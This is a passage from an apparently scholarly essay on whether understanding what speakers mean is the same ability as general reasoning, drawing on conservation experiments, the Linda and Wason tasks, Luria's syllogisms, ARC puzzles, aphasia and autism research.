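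RSA ends the regress with the literal listener, who knows what the words mean and doesn't think about the speaker. A gesture with no agreed meaning doesn't provide that starting point, though pointing and mime offer something like it. Schelling's game, in which two people win money by thinking of the same number, has no such starting point. In that game, 1,000 is the right answer only because each player expects the other to choose it, but the boat in the river puzzle would hold 200 pounds whatever anyone expected.

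This is a real difference between the two kinds of problem, but it doesn't show that only one of them is a problem. Economists study games like Schelling's as problems of coordination. The difference does rule out the idea that the hearer does the understanding alone. Levinson describes a speaker of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, who said that he had come across "Without Ears", the nickname of a deaf man. He also pointed towards the man's old home, but his listener wasn't looking. The speaker watched the listener's face, saw no clear sign of recognition, and supplied the full name, Tommy Confen. English speakers do much the same. They try the smallest clue that might work and add to it if it fails, so speaker and listener work out together who is meant.

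In *Human Communication and the Interaction Engine*, a chapter of his 2025 book, Levinson describes a game on a board of nine squares. One player has to show the other where to go using only the movements of a cursor. For example, a player might go to the partner's square, jiggle the cursor there and then move on to his own. People can do this, and brain scans show activity in the same area, behind the temple, when one player plans a signal and when the other interprets it. That fits the idea that the receiver reconstructs the sender's plan, but it doesn't show whether people solve ordinary puzzles in the same way.

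The chapter also notes that a signal is easier to understand once it has worked. The colleague with cappuccino foam on her lip had to work out why Levinson was wiping his own lip, but the next time he does it, she will know at once. The same gesture with the same meaning is a novel problem for her only the first time.

### Whose point of view?

In *Language Users as Problem Solvers* (1998), the psychologist Boaz Keysar argues that a hearer first interprets words from his own point of view, using everything he happens to know. The hearer considers what the speaker knows only afterwards, as a correction that is slow and takes effort. Keysar thinks most theories are mistaken about which problem a hearer solves. Philosophers have usually supposed that the hearer starts from the literal meaning and asks what the speaker intended by it.

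Suppose a man opens the door to his daughter's friend, who asks, "Is she ready?" His daughter and his wife are both getting ready to go out, but the friend can't know that his wife is. If he took the friend's point of view from the start, he would think only of his daughter. Keysar and his students modelled an experiment on this situation. People were slower to identify the right person, and made more mistakes, when something only they knew made a second person a possible match.

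Outsiders make a similar mistake about what other people will understand. In another of Keysar's experiments, Mark eats at a restaurant that June recommended and leaves her a note: "marvelous, just marvelous." Readers who knew that he had hated the meal thought June more likely to detect sarcasm than readers who knew that he had enjoyed it. June had only the note in both cases, so she was equally likely to detect sarcasm in each. The difference disappeared when Mark had hated the meal but was hiding it to spare her feelings. This suggests that once readers had worked out what Mark meant, they thought his words conveyed it, and that they weren't just confusing what they knew with what June knew.

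Keysar argues that listeners save effort by ignoring most of the ambiguity in what they hear, and that they usually still get the meaning right because two people in conversation generally know much the same things. RSA describes the interpretations listeners reach rather than how they reach them, so it could still be right about those interpretations.

The cake-mix experiment seems to count against Keysar's view. Eye movements showed that by the time people recognised the word "pass", they already expected the cook to want something from a particular place. They took the cook's needs into account almost immediately, with no sign of a slow correction. But both people in that kitchen could presumably see the same packages, so listeners may still be slow to allow for what a speaker doesn't know, even if they quickly consider what she is trying to do. Keysar observes that a hearer who uses shared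 knowledge is also using his own knowledge, so his use of it doesn't prove that he was thinking about the other person.

### How much effort does it take?

In a suitable context, people understand metaphors, idioms and indirect requests as quickly as literal speech, according to experiments that Keysar reviews. The only exception he mentions is a metaphor that refers to a particular person or thing. People also grasp familiar metaphors automatically, even when the literal meaning would have made sense. These experiments refuted the view, once held by many psychologists, that a hearer tries the literal meaning first and looks for another only if it makes no sense. They also count against the idea that hearers work through each remark like a puzzle, because nonliteral remarks should then take longer to understand.

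Drawing the implicature from "some" to "not all" can take more effort. In 2004 the psychologists Lewis Bott and Ira Noveck asked people whether sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals" were true. Those who said no, because all elephants are mammals, generally took longer than those who said yes. In 2007 Wim De Neys and Walter Schaeken found that people drew this implicature somewhat less often while they were trying to remember a pattern of dots. Later experiments have found little or no delay in some contexts, so the effort seems to depend on how readily "all" comes to mind.

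Allowing for another person's point of view also takes effort. The readers of Mark's note made a larger error when they had to answer quickly. Keysar reports a similar result for speakers who described a circle to a partner. With time to think, they were less likely to call it "small" when their partner could not see the larger circle next to it. When they had to start speaking within a second and a half, they relied on the hidden circle as much as on one both people could see.

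Speed alone doesn't show whether understanding a speaker relies on a module or a practised skill, because both are fast. The effect of a memory load is more informative. If remembering dots interferes with working out an implicature, the two tasks probably draw on the same limited resource. Carpenter, Just and Shell found that keeping track of goals in memory matters for reasoning tests too. Sperber and Wilson can accept this, because they say that people turn to deliberate reasoning when spontaneous reasoning fails to produce a satisfactory interpretation.

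### What follows for the definitions

If the reduction succeeds completely, and people understand hints with the same ability they use to solve the river puzzle, then the husband who fetches the coats is solving a problem too, and general intelligence doesn't need a second definition. Understanding speakers might still be an excellent sign of that ability, or the purpose for which our ancestors first needed it, but it would be only one of many uses. However, the fit of the equations isn't enough to show that the same ability is at work in both cases. Seeing a cup can also be described as a search for the object that best explains a pattern of light, but that doesn't show that people see cups by general reasoning.

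Suppose instead that it fails because Sperber and Wilson are right about the module. The puzzle tradition's definition would then leave out an impressive human ability. But the claim that understanding speakers is the core of *general* intelligence would face a more serious problem, since a mechanism that evolved for a single task isn't what lets one mind cook, keep accounts and read a map. Sperber and Wilson don't make that claim. They attribute human adaptability to the huge store of information that people collect without any immediate use for it. A comprehension module would help people collect this information from one another, so comprehension could be a source of their versatility without being the same thing as versatility.

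The experiments fit best with the view that understanding a speaker is problem solving only in hard cases. Interpreting an unfamiliar gesture, or a remark that depends on what the speaker doesn't know, takes the same kind of effort as solving a puzzle. Most conversation doesn't, even when the sentences are new to the hearer. A schoolchild who has learned long division can divide two numbers she has never seen before, but this isn't a novel problem for her because she already has a method. A hearer likewise has a method for understanding new sentences, so by the puzzle tradition's definition, most of what he understands doesn't test his general intelligence. Anyone who thinks it does has to explain what is intelligent about using the method or having acquired it.

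## Do reasoning tests measure whether people understand the examiner?

People taking a reasoning test have to understand the examiner before they can start on the problem, which is easy to forget because it usually takes so little effort. The sixty-year-old who imagined a system of ropes on the river reasoned well enough about the problem he thought he had heard. If many wrong answers are like his, reasoning tests partly measure how well people guess what an examiner wants. Since the 1970s, psychologists have investigated this by keeping a problem the same and changing what the examiner seems to mean by it.

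### The naughty teddy

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget wanted to know when children realise that rearranging things doesn't change how many there are. He laid out two equal rows of counters and asked a child whether they had the same number. When the child agreed, he spread out one row and asked again. Children under about seven often said that the longer row now had more. Piaget concluded that they lacked the logic to separate number from length.

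In *Conservation Accidents* (1974), James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suspected that the children were answering a different question. They tested 80 children, aged four years two months to six years three months, on number and length. In one version the experimenter rearranged the materials, as Piaget had. In the other, a "naughty teddy" escaped from his box and disturbed the materials while trying to spoil the game. Fifty children answered correctly after the teddy's accident, but only 13 did after the experimenter's deliberate change. McGarrigle and Donaldson reasoned that an adult who carefully changes the length of a row and then asks about it seems to be asking about length, so a child who uses her actions to work out what she means will get the answer wrong.

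JoVE, a video journal of laboratory methods, describes a small replication with 20 children aged four to six, each of whom saw only one version. Their answers were correct 12% of the time when the experimenter moved the objects and 62% of the time when the teddy did.

Save My Exams' *Development of Conservation (AQA GCSE Psychology)* gives the objection that the teddy distracted the children, who might not have noticed that the counters had moved. Chris Moore and Douglas Frye tested this in 1986 by having the teddy actually add or remove a counter, and children tended to say that nothing had changed. This suggests that some of the correct answers in the original experiment came from inattention. But Paul Light and colleagues had found a similar effect in 1979 without a teddy. An adult poured pasta shells into a beaker of a different shape, with the excuse that the first beaker had a chipped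 rim. About 70% of the five- and six-year-olds then said that the amount was the same, compared with 5% when the adult gave no reason.

*Inhibitory control and visuo-spatial reversibility in Piaget's seminal number conservation task* examines an explanation unrelated to conversation, that solvers have to suppress the shortcut "longer means more". The shortcut can't explain the whole teddy effect, because a row looks just as long whoever moved it. It may explain why more than a third of the children still failed after the teddy moved the row by accident.

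Children may also make errors because the examiner asks the same question before and after the change. If a parent asks "Did you wash your hands?" and then asks again, the child can infer that the first answer was wrong. Judith Samuel and Peter Bryant (1984) therefore tested 252 children aged five to eight and asked some of them only once, after the change. Five-year-olds averaged 7.3 errors in twelve trials with one question and 8.5 with two, while eight-year-olds averaged 1.3 and 1.7. A single question helped at every age, but the youngest children still got most trials wrong. ShortCutsTV's *Samuel & Bryant (1984)* (2011) gives an alternative explanation from Costas Porpodas, that the extra question interferes with a child's memory of how things were before the change.

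Baucal, Arcidiacono and Budjevac (2012), in *Is there an equal (amount of) juice?*, measured the effect of the conversation by itself. They showed 104 first-graders in Serbia two identical glasses with the same amount of liquid, asked whether the amounts were equal, poured one into a third identical glass, and asked again. Although the liquid looked the same as before, 58 children changed their answer. The same children also took the standard test, in which the liquid went into a taller, thinner glass. The repeated question cannot be the whole explanation for failing that test, because 11 of the 58 children who had changed their answer passed it, and 28 of the 46 who had kept their answer failed. An earlier study of 58 children by Baucal and Stepanović (2006), *Conservation or conversation*, also found a pattern that the repeated question could not explain. Many children respond to what the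 adult seems to want, but many also have real trouble with quantity.

Some of Piaget's other questions raise the same difficulty. A child who sees five daisies and three roses may say that there are more daisies than flowers. *The class inclusion question* argues that her answer depends on what she thinks the questioner means. If she takes "flowers" to mean the other flowers, she is right.

Even tests of theory of mind can have this problem. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes research on why four-year-olds can fail questions about a character whose belief is *true*, although three-year-olds pass them. The four-year-olds did much better when they got these questions before the harder ones about false beliefs. The researchers suggested that the questions seemed so easy that the children suspected a trick, which would mean they failed because they were thinking about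 the examiner's intentions.

### What does "probable" mean?

Adults also sometimes answer a different question from the one they were asked. Styles and Kovic report in *Experimental Pragmatics and the Experimenter-As-Idiot Fallacy* that about two-thirds of the participants in one of their experiments misunderstood the instructions. These participants assumed that the wording contained a mistake and answered the question they thought Styles and Kovic had intended.

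The best-known dispute of this kind is about Linda, whom the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman invented. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by their probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" ($T$) and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" ($T$ and $F$). Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so

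$$P(T \text{ and } F) \le P(T)$$

Most people ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", even if they had studied statistics. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 142 students only these two options, 85% made the same choice.

Lee (2006), in *Gricean Charity*, sets out the conversational defence. Grice held that hearers expect a speaker's remarks to be relevant and to contain no more information than necessary. An examiner who only wanted people to apply the rule above would have no reason to describe Linda, so a reader who assumes the description is relevant will look for an interpretation of the question that makes it so. "Probable" can also mean plausible, or reasonable given the evidence. The description gives several reasons to think Linda is a feminist but none to think she works in a bank, so in this sense the longer statement is more probable.

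In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999), Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer asked people to choose from a list the terms that best matched "probability" in the Linda problem. According to Lee, only 12% of the choices were mathematical terms, such as "frequency" or "percentage". People also make fewer errors when the question is about numbers of people, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. In an experiment that Klaus Fiedler published in 1988, the error rate fell from 91% to 22%. The new wording clears up an ambiguous word, but it also makes it easier to picture the feminist bank tellers as part of the group of bank tellers, so a defender of Tversky and Kahneman can say that it makes the reasoning easier.

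Someone who sees both statements might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman had already tried changing it to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The error rate was still 57%, but Don Dulany and Denis Hilton (1991) found that only 28% of people understood the new phrase as intended. In another version, Tversky and Kahneman avoided the word "probability" by asking people which statement they would rather bet on, and 56% still chose the feminist bank teller.

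Some of the errors are still errors under any charitable reading. When Dulany and Hilton asked people what the statement about the bank teller had meant to them, many replied that it didn't matter. Both options made Linda a bank teller, so they thought that this cancelled out and they only had to decide whether she was a feminist. This is bad reasoning about probability, and Lee points out that it is no better as reasoning about plausibility. She uses the case to answer an obvious objection to the conversational defence, that for any wrong answer a clever enough theorist can find a question it answers correctly. She replies that researchers have to find out how people actually understood the question, and that they will sometimes find that people made a mistake.

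In 1998, Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave the Linda problem to 150 students and compared their scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test. The 121 who made the error scored 82 points lower on average than the 29 who avoided it. If people made the error through intelligent interpretation, the best students should make it at least as often as the others. But supporters of the conversational reading can reply that people who do well on the SAT are good at guessing what examiners want. The correlation can't settle the matter, because both sides can predict that students with high SAT scores will avoid the error more often.

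### Four cards

Peter Wason's card task led to a bolder claim, because researchers predicted which versions people would solve. In a standard version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is "If there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", and people must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether it is true. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Usually about one person in ten gets this right. Most choose E alone, or E and 4.

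Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto (1995), in *Relevance Theory Explains the Selection Task*, argued that most people interpret the rule as they would any remark, working out its consequences only until they seem relevant enough, and don't reason about the logic of the task. The first consequence they reach is usually that some cards have both a vowel and an even number, so they choose the cards that show a vowel or an even number. On this account, an experimenter can help people succeed by making the combination the rule forbids easy to think of and worth finding.

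In one experiment, a machine prints a 4 or a 6 on the front of each card and an A or an E on the back. It should print an E behind every 6. The manager finds that it has sometimes printed an A behind a 6, repairs it, and says that if a card has a 6 on the front, it has an E on the back. In this context, he clearly means that there are no more cards with a 6 and an A. A little over half the participants chose the right cards to turn over, 6 and A. Far fewer did so when the story didn't mention the fault and the machine could print either letter behind either number.

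Until then, the best explanation of why some versions are easy was Leda Cosmides's proposal that people have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats. People do well, for example, when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. But nobody is cheating in the story of the machine. In 2000, Cosmides, Laurence Fiddick and John Tooby replied that relevance theory can't predict what people will find relevant without a theory of the mechanisms they use to represent a situation. This is a fair criticism of relevance theory in general, though Sperber, Cara and Girotto did predict the results of this experiment.

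The result is awkward for the puzzle tradition, because psychologists had treated the task as a pure test of reasoning for almost thirty years. It is also awkward for anyone who thinks that understanding speakers is the core of general intelligence. On Sperber, Cara and Girotto's own account, people fail the original task because they rely solely on the ability that serves them well in conversation. Those who solve it do something more, which is well described as testing possibilities that didn't come to mind first.

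### Bears in the Far North

In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed peasants in Central Asia, many of whom had never been to school. He told them that all bears are white in the Far North, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. Then he asked what colour the bears there are. One man replied that he had seen only a black bear and couldn't speak about what he hadn't seen. When Luria asked him to go by the words alone, he said that one could believe an old man who had seen a white bear, but that he himself had never seen one. A younger man then volunteered that, going by Luria's words, the bears there must be white.

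Luria thought that people who refused in this way had not yet learned to reason from words alone, and that schooling would teach them. But the older man had a good reason for his answer if Luria was sincerely asking about bears. In ordinary conversation, a person who states a fact vouches for it, and it is foolish to vouch for the colour of bears in a place one has never visited. The younger man realised that Luria was not really asking about bears, and by adding "from your words" he gave the conclusion without vouching for it.

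In Liberia in the 1960s, Michael Cole and colleagues gave Kpelle villagers reasoning problems. In one problem, they said that Flumo and Yakpalo always drink cane juice together and that Flumo is drinking it now, then asked whether Yakpalo is too. One man answered that Yakpalo had gone to his farm that day. He treated the problem as the start of a story about two neighbours and continued it.

Sylvia Scribner, who worked with Cole, pointed out that such answers often contain sound logic. She told a Kpelle farmer that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, then asked whether Mr Smith is a Kpelle man. The farmer said that if you know a person, you can answer a question about him, but that he didn't know Mr Smith and so couldn't answer. He had reasoned from a general rule and a particular fact, as a syllogism requires, but had used his own premises instead of Scribner's.

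If unschooled adults fail because they take the question to be about the real world, a hint that it isn't should help them. Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris tested this in Brazil in 2005. When they asked adults with little or no schooling to imagine that the facts in the problem held on a distant planet, the adults reasoned from those facts more accurately.

Defenders of the puzzle tradition can reply that treating a problem as closed, and ignoring everything one knows except what the problem states, may itself be a valuable intellectual skill. Mathematicians and lawyers depend on it, and people who learn it can solve many problems that others can't. On this view, Luria's subjects lacked a useful skill, though they were not stupid. Those in the pragmatic tradition can accept this and add that people learn the skill from teachers, by finding out how they are expected to answer a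 strange kind of question.

### Taking away the words

A test with hardly any words, such as Raven's matrices, is an obvious remedy, but it can still depend on a habit of taking abstract problems seriously, which Luria's peasants had no reason to acquire. Among college students, who all know what a puzzle is, differences in score probably owe little to misunderstanding the examiner. This is harder to say of people from different generations. Between 1952 and 1982, young Dutchmen's scores on a test made up of Raven's items rose by the equivalent of about 20 IQ points. James Flynn, who drew attention to such rises, came to think that modern life had taught people to take abstract problems seriously.

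Wordless puzzles also have authors. Legg and Hutter said that almost everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 because people prefer simple hypotheses. One could equally say that people ask what the author of the series had in mind. Both explanations predict the same answer for a series that somebody wrote, but only the preference for simplicity can help with a pattern that has no author, such as the dates on which a river floods. People do find patterns in nature, so they can't rely entirely on working out what an author had in mind.

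The LARC study, *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (2022) by Samuel Acquaviva and colleagues, separated finding a rule from understanding someone else's description of it. It used 400 of Chollet's original ARC puzzles, in which a solver works out from a few examples how to turn one coloured grid into another. One person saw the examples and wrote instructions. A second person saw only the instructions and a new grid, and had to produce the right result. The study collected successful instructions for 88% of the puzzles.

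The second person didn't need to be good at discovering rules, because someone else had already discovered them. For researchers in the puzzle tradition, this is a reason to keep words out of such tests, since a single sentence can turn a novel problem into a routine one. Researchers in the pragmatic tradition can point out that the instructions differed from computer programs, because writers often told the reader what to expect or how to check the result, as well as what to do, and relied on the reader to work out the rest. People can evidently share most solutions to these puzzles in ordinary language, which helps explain how a society can know so much more than any of its members could discover.

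The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test that tries to remove instructions altogether. Players face small games they have never seen, and nobody tells them the rules or the goal. The designers may not use letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". AI systems are told only that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win, so they have to work out what counts as winning.

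Yet the designers still communicate with the player. The foundation says each game's first level is meant to "communicate the core interaction pattern". Ten members of the public tried each game. If fewer than two could finish it, it went back to its designer, and the team studied recordings to see where people had got stuck. Levinson's Guugu Yimithirr speaker did much the same when he replaced a nickname that hadn't worked. The designers of the remaining games have made themselves understood to at least some people. The human players also earned \$5 for each game they solved, so they knew there was something to solve.

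A player who knows this can assume that the objects on the screen are there for a reason, and that she will learn something in the first level that she needs later. Proponents of the pragmatic tradition can therefore argue that people do well at these games partly because they are good at guessing what others intend, and that the test measures this skill along with exploration and planning.

Defenders of the test can answer that the player doesn't need to think about the designer. The game responds to each key press in the same way whatever anyone intended, so she can find the goal by trying things and noticing what happens. Guessing that a designer had some purpose helps her very little, because she still has to discover which of many possible goals it was and how to reach it.

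An experiment like McGarrigle and Donaldson's could show how much players rely on guessing a designer's intentions. Two groups would play the same unfamiliar games, but one would be told that a person had designed them and the other that a computer had generated them at random. If the first group needed fewer moves, that guessing would be part of what the games measure. If both groups needed the same number, players might still be relying on habits from games that people made, so a stricter version would also include games that really were random.

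## Can people have one ability without the other?

Healthy adults use both reasoning and an understanding of other people in almost everything they do, so it is hard to study either ability alone. Brain damage and unusual development sometimes impair one ability but not the other. If each ability can exist without the other, neither can be the whole of general intelligence.

### Arithmetic without grammar

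Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, usually a stroke. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men with severe aphasia, S.A., S.O. and P.R. None could still build a clause of his own. When they heard "The lion killed the man", they could not reliably choose between a picture of that event and a picture of a man killing a lion.

The men then did arithmetic in which order and grouping matter, as they do in grammar. Swapping the numbers in 59 − 13 changes the answer, just as swapping the nouns changes who dies. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but ignoring the brackets and working from left to right gives 24. In another task, the men wrote a number between two whole numbers, then had to keep making it larger, or smaller, without reaching the whole number at that end.

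| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken sentences to pictures (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtractions such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Sums with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |
| Numbers that approach a limit (out of 30) | 30 | 29 | 19 |

Most of the three men's mistakes with brackets were calculation errors. They ignored the brackets only seven times in total. S.O. added digits to go from 2.9 to 2.99 and 2.995, switched to increasing the last digit, and then went back to adding digits.

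This is strong evidence that adults don't need grammar for arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about novel problems, because all three men had learned arithmetic long before they lost their language, and S.O. had been a university professor who knew advanced mathematics. The men also still understood many single words. Varley and colleagues add that language and mathematics might share one mechanism for handling structure, and that the damage may have cut only language off from it.

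Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review studies that go beyond arithmetic, in which people with severe aphasia could reason logically, work out causes, find their way around and understand what somebody else believed. They also cite brain scans of healthy people showing that the language network, a set of areas mainly in the left hemisphere, responds to sentences whether people hear, read or sign them. The network responds very little while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code.

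The language network responds somewhat when people judge pictures of events, but that doesn't prove they need it. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Anna Ivanova and colleagues gave such a task to two men with severe aphasia, who did as well as healthy people. The men were again S.A. and P.R., so much of the evidence comes from a handful of unusual patients.

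In one larger group of patients, problems with language and reasoning tended to occur together. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, compared 37 people who had aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke with 23 who had the same kind of stroke but no aphasia. When asked to put pictures in order to tell a story, people with aphasia scored 35% on average and the others 61%. Patients with worse comprehension tended to score lower, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the brain damage. Baldo and colleagues suggest that people use inner speech to keep track of a problem.

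The results of their comparison task complicate this. People had to spot what was missing from a drawing, which takes less reasoning than ordering pictures. The gap between the groups was smaller on this task, 49% against 69%, and not statistically significant. But by the test's norms, 19% of the people with aphasia were seriously impaired at spotting the missing part and only 14% at ordering the pictures. If losing language damaged reasoning in particular, one would expect more of them to be impaired at ordering the pictures. The people with aphasia also had about four times as much brain damage on average as the other group, and no statistical correction can fully remove the effect of that difference.

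Both sets of findings can be right. A group average shows what usually happens after a stroke, which may destroy neighbouring areas with different functions, but a single patient who reasons well without grammar is enough to show that this is possible. In her *Keynote presentation* (2023), Varley reports that calculation and theory of mind survive in "some people" with global aphasia, the most severe kind. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* (2026) found a similar spread in number skills. Four participants did well on most tasks, while two were severely impaired.

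### The network for hard problems

Neighbouring areas are a particular problem in the frontal lobes, where language areas lie next to parts of the multiple-demand network. This network, in the frontal and parietal lobes of both hemispheres, becomes active during many kinds of difficult tasks. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues tried to find out whether the multiple-demand network or the language network matters for fluid intelligence (*The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, 2018).

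The researchers first used scans of healthy volunteers to map where each network usually lies, then estimated how much of each network 80 patients with brain injuries had lost. The patients took two tests of unfamiliar puzzles, and the researchers compared their scores with estimates of what they would have scored before the injury. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network tended to have lost more fluid intelligence, with a correlation of −0.30. For damage to the language network, the correlation was only 0.04. When patients had a minute to list as many words as they could beginning with a given letter, damage to the language network predicted worse performance, but damage to the multiple-demand network did not.

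A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the differences between patients. Woolgar and colleagues also excluded anyone with obvious aphasia, so their result concerns moderate damage to the language network and can't show what happens when people lose language almost completely. The cases of S.A., S.O. and P.R. provide some evidence about that.

*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* used a larger sample, 227 patients and 165 healthy people, who took an advanced version of Raven's matrices. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people, and the effect was greater when the damage was on the right side. These results support a link between fluid intelligence and the frontal lobes, but not the parietal half of the multiple-demand network. Because language depends mostly on the left hemisphere, the stronger effect on the right also makes it unlikely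 that solving such puzzles is based on language.

Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is mainly for communication and reflects the sophistication of human thought rather than producing it. Watumull replies in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* that language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself, and isn't *for* anything, any more than art is. But some people who can't tell from a sentence who killed whom can still work out sums with nested brackets, which should be very hard for them if people had to create their thoughts in language.

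### Communicating without sentences

The patients had lost grammar and much of their vocabulary, but they may have kept the ability to work out what somebody means, so these cases don't show that people can reason without pragmatics. Willems, Benn and colleagues tested for that ability in *Communicating without a functioning language system* (2011), using the wordless game on nine squares that Levinson describes. Four men with severe aphasia, including S.A. and P.R., played it with a researcher. In some rounds the sender had to show the receiver both where to put her token and which way to turn it.

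The researchers explained the game with pictures and gestures and never mentioned that the players would need to communicate. The men succeeded in 66 to 85% of rounds as senders and in 79 to 83% as receivers, while guessing would have succeeded in at most 12.5%. As senders, they usually moved the token to the partner's square, waited there, and then moved it to their own. One man waited about 16 seconds on the partner's square and 1.5 seconds on others. Waiting doesn't move the token, so it suggests to the partner that the sender is trying to tell her something.

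In the hardest rounds, the sender had a circle and the receiver had a triangle. Turning a circle has no visible effect, so the sender had to find another way to show the triangle's direction. Two of the men wiggled the circle between the partner's square and the next square, and they succeeded about three times in four. S.A. and P.R. mostly just paused. S.A. succeeded in 36% of these rounds and P.R. in 50%.

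Willems and colleagues considered the objection that the men were solving a logic puzzle and not communicating. They replied that healthy senders wait longer if they think their partner is a child, and stop waiting if the partner already knows where to go, so these senders are thinking about the partner's mind. The four men with aphasia chose the same kinds of signal. The game is also a novel problem, so the men's success shows that both abilities can survive severe aphasia, but it doesn't show whether people can have one without the other.

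Theory of mind can survive too. In *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient*, Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006) studied PH, a man who had trouble with sentences that describe beliefs, such as "She thinks that he is at home". He was almost perfect on tests of what somebody mistakenly believes, and did well on a wordless test about one person's belief about another's belief. By contrast, *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* (2025) found that 14 people who were gradually losing their grammar did worse than healthy people on wordless videos about false beliefs, and that those with worse grammar did worse. But their disease was still progressing and may have damaged other abilities too.

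Levinson reasonably counts the survival of communication in aphasia as support for his view that the ability to interact is separate from language and came first. Aphasia is evidence against making language the core of general intelligence, but it leaves open whether understanding what speakers mean is the core. It is harder to reconcile with Davidson's view that only an interpreter of speech can have thoughts. Davidson could reply that these men had interpreted speech for decades before their strokes, or that reading a partner's moves in a game is also interpretation.

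### Reasoning well and missing the hint

People who solve puzzles well but struggle to work out what others mean would be a better test of the pragmatic view, and some autistic people seem to fit that description. In 2007 Michelle Dawson and colleagues compared autistic people's scores on Raven's matrices with their scores on the Wechsler scales, a set of IQ tests that includes many spoken questions. The Raven's scores were 30 percentile points higher on average, and in some cases more than 70. Non-autistic people showed no gap like this. When Sven Bölte and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2009, the gap was much smaller and appeared only in autistic people with Wechsler scores below 85. Tests that rely on conversation may still underestimate how well some autistic people reason.

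Neither comparison measured how well the participants understood hints. *Theory of Mind Deficit versus Faulty Procedural Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes a study that did. In one example, a mother cooks her daughter's favourite meal, the girl keeps watching television without thanking her, and the mother says, "That's what I call politeness!" Autistic participants with an average verbal IQ of about 96 had passed tests of what one person thinks another person believes, but they explained remarks like the mother's correctly less often than the comparison groups did.

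A comparison from autism research comes closer to holding the reasoning constant. In the false-photograph task, a child photographs an object, somebody moves it, and the child has to say where it is in the picture. The logic is the same as in a question about where a person thinks the object is. *The neuroscience of theory of mind* (2006) reports that autistic children often fail the belief question but pass the photograph question.

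Levinson cites autism and Down's syndrome as a double dissociation, in which each group has an ability that the other lacks. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave both groups a false-belief test. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children failed it, while 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome passed, although the autistic children had done better on other mental tests. This is good evidence that success on false-belief tests doesn't simply follow from general reasoning ability. But passing such a test isn't the same as understanding what people mean. *The Contribution of Grammar, Vocabulary and Theory of Mind* points out that some pragmatic inferences, such as those in the simplest of Sperber's strategies, require no thought about the speaker's mind, so results in autism depend on which inferences a study tests.

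In 2012, the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, challenged the idea of a one-sided deficit. He described a "double empathy problem", in which autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because their experiences and expectations differ. In 2016, Rosanna Edey and colleagues found evidence that non-autistic people have trouble understanding autistic people. They asked people from both groups to move two triangles so that one seemed to coax or mock the other. Non-autistic viewers were worse at interpreting the scenes when an autistic person had made them.

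In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along a chain of eight. Chains of autistic people preserved as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, and mixed chains lost more. A larger study by Crompton's group in 2025, with 311 participants, found no significant difference between the three kinds of chain. The extra loss in mixed chains may not be real, but both studies are evidence against the idea that autistic people are generally bad at communicating. Passing on a story is a limited test because it involves few hints.

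If Milton is right, some autistic people who do badly on tests of hints have pragmatic ability that works best with people like themselves. That would fit Keysar's finding that listeners rely on sharing much of the speaker's knowledge. It would also weaken autism as an example of reasoning without pragmatics. An autistic person with a high score on Raven's would show only that someone can reason well without easily understanding what non-autistic people mean.

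Damage to the right hemisphere can leave grammar and vocabulary largely intact while making it hard to understand jokes, sarcasm or indirect requests. Levinson mentions that patients with damage to the right temporal lobe may grasp only the surface meaning of what they hear. Unlike people with aphasia, these patients have kept their language but lost some of their ability to use it. Frank (2018), in *Reviving pragmatic theory of theory of mind*, argues that theory of mind and pragmatics overlap extensively and both depend on the right hemisphere. But these cases don't clearly show that people can lose pragmatics and keep problem solving, because damage to the right side of the frontal lobes also did the most harm to scores on Raven's matrices. A patient who misses jokes may be worse at puzzles as well.

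Studies of single patients separate thinking about minds from controlling one's own thinking more cleanly. Fine, Lumsden and Blair (2001), in *Dissociation between 'theory of mind' and executive functions*, describe a man with early damage to the left amygdala, deep in the brain. He had severe difficulty understanding what other people think, but passed 16 tests of suppressing habitual responses and pursuing goals. *Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Social Communication* recounts the opposite case, from a study by Bird and colleagues (2004), of a patient who had trouble planning and remembering but passed every test of theory of mind. Solving a novel problem takes more than planning, but means-ends analysis would be of little use to someone who couldn't keep to a goal.

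### Do good reasoners understand people better?

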